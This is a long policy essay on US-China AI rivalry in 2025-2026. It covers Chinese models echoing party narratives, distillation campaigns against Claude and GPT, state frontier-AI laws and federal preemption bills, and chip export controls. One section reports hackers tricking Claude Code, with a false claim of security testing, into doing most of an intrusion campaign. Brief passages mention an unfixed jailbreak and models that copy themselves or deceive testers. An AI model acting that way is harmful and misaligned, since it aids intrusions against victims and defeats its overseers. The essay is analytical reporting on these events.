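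In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, on questions that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls politically sensitive. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The difference suggests that Moonshot was mainly trying to satisfy Chinese regulators rather than persuade foreigners, although training on censored Chinese text could produce the same pattern.

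Censorship also makes lack of skill a less convincing excuse for the poor results on dangerous requests. Chinese labs evidently have the staff and methods to change what a model will say when the state insists, so DeepSeek's failure to fix a public jailbreak probably reflects weaker pressure more than inability. But making a model resist a determined attacker is hard on any subject, and users can often get around political refusals too.

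The sceptical reading doesn't explain the warnings about models that copy themselves or deceive their testers, which do nothing to protect the party from criticism. An authoritarian government also has a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody can control, because the party couldn't control it either.

### Where "indifferent to safety" is right and wrong

"Indifferent" was a harsh but roughly accurate description of DeepSeek's practice in 2025. It was less accurate for Z.ai and Moonshot by late 2026, and it was already wrong about the Chinese government when OpenAI wrote to the White House. The government worries about losing control of AI and has said so since at least 2024, but its laws have so far done more to enforce political obedience and protect consumers than to prevent catastrophes. Those priorities don't necessarily show indifference, because the government may think the danger is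 real but distant.

Anthropic's wording in May 2026 was closer to the evidence. The company said that growing concern among Chinese researchers had not yet produced practices equal to those of American labs. Testers can measure that gap, and Chinese companies can close it. Whether the government is indifferent or companies are lax matters for policy, because a worried government with lax companies might accept shared tests or help with safeguards, while an indifferent one would have no reason to negotiate about safety.

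## What distillation and hacking show about Chinese intentions

Since early 2025 American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models. In November 2025 Anthropic also said that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organisations. These accusations are about conduct, which is usually better evidence of intention than official plans or a chatbot's answers. But most of the evidence is in the American companies' own logs, and they have used it to lobby Washington for help.

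### Distillation and the rules against it

Distillation means prompting one model to produce outputs that can train another, as Toner (2026), a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. A developer might send a strong model 50,000 programming problems, discard the bad answers and train a weaker model to imitate the rest. The developer can also have the strong model grade the weaker model's work and use those grades in further training. Distillation doesn't give the developer the strong model's weights, and the weaker model gains only some of the strong model's abilities.

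According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a lab there breaks its rules by using Claude for any purpose.

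Breaking terms of service is normally a breach of contract, but when distillation also breaks the law is less clear. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover it. Copyright offers little help, because American law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Trade secret law might protect the hidden reasoning behind an answer, but is unlikely to protect the answer itself, which any customer can buy. The best legal case probably concerns how a lab got access, since lying about one's identity to open thousands of accounts could count as fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic asked for a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests it wasn't certain that existing law prohibits them.

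### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and investigated with Microsoft whether DeepSeek had taken data without permission. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). An internal review had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached OpenAI's models through outside routing services, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers.

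Eleven days later Anthropic published a more detailed report on three Chinese labs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
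| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the subject of OpenAI's memo, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that so little data would hardly affect DeepSeek's next model. His point is about how much DeepSeek gained from Claude, not whether it broke the rules or what it may have taken from other American companies.

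In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily exceed that, so only someone who could see all the accounts together would notice anything odd.

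Chinese labs often reach Claude through proxy services, which Anthropic says mix distillation with other customers' ordinary requests. To count a lab's exchanges, Anthropic has to separate the two. It says it looks for huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, but it hasn't published the data or an error rate, so outsiders can't check its totals. Its identification of the labs is probably more reliable, since traces leading to named researchers are hard to explain any other way.

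### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign actors, and China in particular, of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release products that look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also thought the copied abilities might not last as American companies got better at detection. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten any Chinese lab.

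In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In the same statement, Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" but objected to large, covert campaigns aimed at proprietary technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the fullest official account in an advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models each had used. They said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excluded the cost of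 data it had acquired through malicious distillation.

The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the government could be aware of the campaigns without directing them, and that even its awareness was only "likely". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarised the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

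Much of the public discussion, including Amodei's July post on open-weight models, has ignored this distinction. CyberScoop accuses China in its headline and describes distillation as critical to the country's industrial policy, but the sentence it quotes from the agencies is about the companies' strategy. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, had called distillation "part of the CCP's playbook" in response to OpenAI's memo about one company.

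### Beijing's replies

Most of the accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment.

The Chinese government has defended the accused companies. In July its commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, it accused Washington of a "double standard" and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation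 claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The Chinese developers published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic tries to keep Chinese labs from using its own.

The charge of a double standard is stronger on copyright. Chinese developers could defend training on Claude's answers with OpenAI's own argument for fair use, that a model learns patterns from the works it trains on. American labs can reply that their customers agreed to a contract and that the Chinese labs used false identities to get around it. That difference is real, but it makes the offence mainly deception, and "theft" is harder to justify.

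Chinese officials were less combative in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account of the Chinese response comes from one unnamed American official, and neither government would comment.

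### Who decided to copy the models

The companies had good commercial reasons to distil Claude even without an order from Beijing. They mostly wanted coding and agent skills, which customers pay for. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, as a company trying to improve its product would be expected to do. The six companies also seem to have collected much of the same material separately. A state programme would more likely have gathered the answers once and shared them, though Beijing often lets companies compete to reach the same goal.

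One part of Anthropic's report does show the state's influence. DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. This shows that DeepSeek was following China's censorship rules, but not that an official told it to use Claude.

There is better evidence that the state tolerates the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models, though officials could guess that many would choose the best models available. Beijing has known about Washington's complaint since the Chengdu meeting at the latest.

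This kind of tolerance is weak evidence of hostility, because governments rarely enforce a foreign company's terms of service against their own firms. Refusing to act against proven fraud would be stronger evidence. Chinese officials reportedly said in Chengdu that they were open to acting on real theft, but they made no commitments. Washington could test whether they would act by giving them the evidence in one case, such as the accounts Anthropic traced to DeepSeek researchers.

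The Chinese state is more directly involved in military research. AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems* says Reuters also examined more than 80 academic publications and patents, and found that researchers connected to the Chinese army had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialised systems. Many such researchers work for the state, so the state as well as companies has trained systems on American models' outputs. This supports Anthropic's warning that American AI could end up serving the Chinese military, but it is not evidence that the army ordered the commercial labs' campaigns.

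### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. They had convinced Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

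Anthropic did not explain publicly how it had reached that conclusion. Analysts usually compare the attackers' servers, tools, working hours and targets with those of known groups. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained none of the technical indicators that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The company also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

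Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta was promoting open models, so he had an interest too. Anthropic admitted in its report that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the report was not purely an advertisement for Claude.

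These criticisms are mostly about how much Claude did and how little Anthropic published. The claim about China remains unproved, but it is plausible because there is so much other evidence of Chinese state hacking. In 2024, for example, leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, showed that it sold hacking services to the police and intelligence agencies. "State-sponsored" may refer to a contractor like i-Soon rather than government employees.

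If Anthropic is right, this attack is the only one of these cases in which the state probably chose the operation's purpose. It supports the company's argument that Beijing would use more powerful AI to spy on other countries. But most large states spy, including the United States, and their spy agencies use whatever tools work best. The attack isn't evidence that China is racing to AGI or controls its AI labs. The hackers used an American model even though they could have run a Chinese one on their own machines, where no foreign company could watch them.

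### What outsiders can check

Chinese researchers have published some of their distillation work. Reuters found a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in an April 2025 paper. These papers show that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. They also suggest that the researchers considered this normal, since people rarely publish a method they consider theft. The papers don't confirm Anthropic's figures for secret campaigns through false accounts.

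Testing the finished models is less conclusive. A Chinese model may call itself Claude or ChatGPT because its developer distilled one of them, or because it was trained on web text that those chatbots wrote.

The number of accusers may make the case look better confirmed than it is. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have their own logs, so their reports do support one another, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors. The government's reports may add less, because the three agencies may have relied on the companies' logs rather than on intelligence of their own. If so, their advisory gives the companies' evidence more authority without adding to it. Commentators have already begun to treat the matter as settled. Just Security, citing the February disclosures, wrote that it was "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

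The companies' motives give reasons both to doubt their accusations and to believe them. RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in its June letter Anthropic asked Congress for chip controls and for clearer antitrust rules that would let American labs share information about these attacks. The accusation also gives American companies a flattering explanation of why cheaper rivals are catching up. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers disputed this. But investors expect Anthropic to go public, and a company in that position has little to gain from announcing that competitors can copy its main product, which is some reason to believe it.

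Secrecy could also harm innocent customers. The three agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. As The Next Web noted, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A court can test such evidence properly. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets, which it said he had shared with two Chinese companies. His lawyers could challenge the evidence before a jury convicted him in January 2026. A lawsuit over distillation would let an accused lab examine the logs in the same way. It would be quicker for Anthropic and OpenAI to let independent researchers examine a sample of the accounts, with customers' names removed, to check how the companies told distillation from ordinary use and how often they got it wrong.

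## Whether state AI laws would hand China the lead

American AI companies, and officials who agree with them, have often said that state AI laws help China. OpenAI called the supposed gain "regulatory arbitrage" in March 2025. The full argument needs four premises:

1. State laws slow American AI developers down.
2. Chinese developers escape those laws.
3. The slowdown is large enough to cost America its lead, or a good part of it.
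4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the laws prevent.

People who fear Beijing will find the fourth point easier to accept. The first three hold up better against some laws than others. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a paper by the technology trade group's chief economist, counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. Only a few state laws deal with frontier models.

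### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

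A developer largely decides what its framework contains, but must then follow it and may not mislead the public about it. No official has to approve a model before its release. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the bill's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state and federal proposals, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them. A third law, Illinois's SB 315, adds independent audits.

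### What compliance costs beside a training run

The most detailed estimate of what such laws would cost comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% at most. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as an overall figure.

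Alexander put America's lead at ten times China's computing power, which he thought was worth one to two years. If a tenfold advantage is worth that much time, the time lost to a higher training bill can be worked out with logarithms. A 1% increase, for example, takes away log₁₀(1.01), or about 0.4%, of the lead. The first two rows below use his figures, and the last two use much harsher ones:

| Compliance cost | Training cost | Increase | A tenfold lead becomes | Time lost |
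|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $25 billion | 0.1% | 9.99 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| $250 million | $25 billion | 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| $250 million | $2.5 billion | 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The third row matters because Alexander's figure for GPT-6 was a guess, and may be far too high for a single training run. The American lead may also be shorter than he thought. The Commerce Department's May 2026 analysis put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind, and a month would be a noticeable part of that. But the laws would use up half of that lead or more only if they cost about as much as the training itself. The cost of SB 53 is probably nearer the top of the table, because the largest developers were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks before California required it.

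Delay could matter more than money, since a law could hold back a finished model for two months even if the paperwork cost little. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the developer would have to wait only for tests it had not yet finished.

The trade group CCIA gives a far larger estimate, saying that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035 and would help America beat China. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from economic growth. CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the entire gain to preemption. That would make sense only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. CCIA contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, where it says such laws would slow adoption and delay most of the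 benefits. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%, but gives no evidence for that number. Its estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so even a correct total would be weak evidence about SB 53.

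The industry has a better case against laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required schools, hospitals and employers that used AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander, who thinks frontier safety laws cost little, feared that laws like Colorado's would discourage small organisations from using AI at all. He also thought China's best chance of beating America was in applying AI, which fits what Chinese officials say they want.

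Business groups make much the same point about costs. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a projection that one California privacy rule on algorithms would cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argued that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of differing state rules but small ones cannot. These concerns are reasonable, but nobody has shown how much such laws slow the spread of AI, or how much China would gain as a result. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a milder one based mainly on notices.

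### Whether Chinese developers escape

As written, SB 53 applies to Chinese companies too. It defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained a large enough model, with no mention of nationality or location. Alibaba's revenue is well above the law's threshold, so if it offered Californians a model above the computing threshold, it would have to publish the same reports as Google.

DeepSeek's R1 would not have been covered, and neither would the same model from an American start-up, because its training computation was below the threshold. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

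As OpenAI said, Chinese companies have an advantage because state laws are harder to enforce against them. California can sue OpenAI, which is based there, and collect the fine, but a Beijing company with no office or assets in the state could ignore a judgment. California also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The state is not known to have used SB 53 against a Chinese developer.

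But a federal safety law would not remove this advantage, because it would also be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against Moonshot. The federal government could at least threaten to shut a foreign company out of the American market. Still, this part of the argument is an objection to regulating American developers at all, whether the states or Congress do it.

Chinese developers also face rules at home, some stricter than American ones, although most deal with political content and consumer protection. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a 2025 article defending state laws, points out that these rules did not stop Chinese companies from catching up. The companies might have caught up faster without them, but their progress is evidence against the idea that regulation quickly leaves a country unable to compete.

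### Weighing the lead against the harms

The fourth premise compares the harms that state laws prevent with the loss of America's whole lead. If SB 53 delays developers by only a few days, those harms should be compared with the loss of a few days of that lead.

The benefits are uncertain too. If five companies each spent $25 million a year on compliance, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 12.5 percentage points to be worth the $125 million total, which is a lot to expect from disclosure rules. But it would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by only an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks AI could cause disasters on that scale can reasonably support the law, while others may think it a waste of money, and neither view depends much on China.

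State laws might even help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies as well as criminals. The effect may be small, because the law sets no minimum standard of security. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules later.

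### The case for one standard that doesn't depend on China

AI developers usually offer the same model in every state, because it would be hard to train one version for California and another for Texas. They will therefore tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Voters in Texas then live under a law they had no say in. In an interview with Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, compared this to fumes escaping from a laboratory. He argued that states can usefully experiment with policy only while the effects stay within their borders.

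A federal agency would also be better placed to do the work because it could draw on classified intelligence and CAISI's testers, which a state emergency office can't. Developers would report an incident once, to people with the expertise to respond, instead of filing in California, New York and Illinois under different deadlines. With three similar laws this is a nuisance, since a company can meet the shortest deadline, but it would become a bigger problem if 20 states wrote their own definitions of an incident or demanded their own audits. The economist Will Rinehart made a similar argument to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, recommending narrow federal preemption because of the cost of a patchwork of badly designed state laws.

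This is a good argument for replacing state laws on frontier AI with a federal law at least as strong, and it would hold even if China had no AI industry. It does not support overriding state laws and putting nothing in their place, which the House voted to do in 2025.

### From SB 1047 to the Senate vote

The companies' first big fight over a state AI law concerned California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Opponents said it would drive developers out of California and discourage open models, and some added that China would benefit. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how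 people used them. SB 53 kept the emphasis on transparency and left out most of SB 1047's heavier duties.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on nearly all state AI laws, not only those on frontier models, as part of President Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz introduced a version in the Senate. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, he revised it after the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns. The revised text tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, but the centre thought states that kept their AI laws would probably risk their share of the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme.

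Supporters tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed when Republican senator Marsha Blackburn decided it would not protect children and musicians well enough. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Most senators want America to stay ahead of China in AI, but almost none would give up their states' laws for that reason.

### Advertising about China

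Companies and their allies have also made this argument to the public. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has for years suggested in advertisements that strict regulation of American technology companies would help China. It used this message against antitrust bills before applying it to AI.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, is a newer and richer campaigner. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. That November, Build American AI, a linked non-profit, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law. It later paid social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI. Viewers may not realise that people with a stake in the policy paid for these videos.

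The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders said that laws like his would help China win, but advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that did work for immigration authorities. The campaign evidently thought that Democratic voters in Manhattan would care more about immigration than about Chinese AI.

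By September 2026, OpenAI itself was working with the states. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that Chris Lehane called the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan thought OpenAI cared more about who wrote the rules than about whether they came from Washington or the states. That would explain why OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 while its president paid for a campaign to override state laws.

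### What the White House tried

President Trump made the China argument himself in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard to keep America ahead, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). Supporters' attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported.

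On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some laws like Colorado's would be invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

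### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, used the China argument against federal regulation. He said an agency for AI would be like a department of motor vehicles, with long queues of models waiting for approval, and would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, and that most people support licensing drivers.

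Sacks is right that waiting for approval would erode a developer's lead. A three-month wait would reduce it far more than the testing required by SB 53. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes developers wait for approval. Sacks is also partly wrong about China, where the security assessments required of many chatbots can delay a release too.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, had already attacked this kind of argument in a 2025 op-ed. According to Axios, he called it a "fraud" by companies that only wanted profit, and said he had learned from meetings in Silicon Valley that the companies were really racing each other. He also argued that America needs regulation to beat China. But his meetings could not show whether the companies' claims about cost were wrong.

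### The bills of 2026

Congress began to consider narrower proposals in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The two House members then introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers a draft of its own, which leaked in October. All three would give the public some federal protection in exchange for the state laws they override:

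| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties under federal law |
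| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Laws on frontier AI, including state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluations, and a way for officials to ask a court to block a model |

Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also relied on distinguishing between developing a model and using it, which can be hard to do. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of a chatbot law that would require a company to change how it trains its model.

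Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would keep America "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill would put federal duties, including publishing safety reports, on the same companies that California regulates, so he probably doesn't think that publishing such reports would hand China the lead.

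### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Politico published the company's confidential draft of such a law on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft was genuine and said it reflected policies the company had openly supported since June (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

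Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would examine the companies and their models and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

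In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, so they might compete to offer the easiest audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The department could not raise safety standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were gone. But Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

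Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft in response to the backlash. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement at length and rejects most of it, saying the draft was not the very strong federal standard Anthropic had always said it would require.

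That is the right test of whether Anthropic changed its position, because the company has said since 2024 that it would accept preemption only in exchange for a strong national law. The draft offered more than the 2025 moratorium, but critics had good reason to doubt that it was strong enough. In his passage on preemption, Cimino compared AI with nuclear safety and medical devices, which federal rules already cover, and did not mention China. Anthropic has warned Washington about Beijing as forcefully as any AI company, yet it argued for a national standard on other grounds.

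### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and states were adopting AI laws that the industry opposed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a "floor", so the federal standard would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. California could still go further than Congress, and companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that having to do so would help China.

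## Whether chip controls follow from the claims about Beijing

Even if Anthropic is right that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to crush dissent at home and coerce other countries, that alone doesn't justify a ban on chip sales. A ban also has to keep enough computing power away from Chinese laboratories, during the years that matter, without doing more harm than good. Nvidia says a ban mainly helps its Chinese competitor, Huawei. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic is wrong about which years matter.

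### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

| Date | What Washington decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set speeds, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the H800 to fall below the limits |
| October 2023 | New limits that covered the H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world | The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it |
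| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | The first chips reached China in mid-2026 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence |

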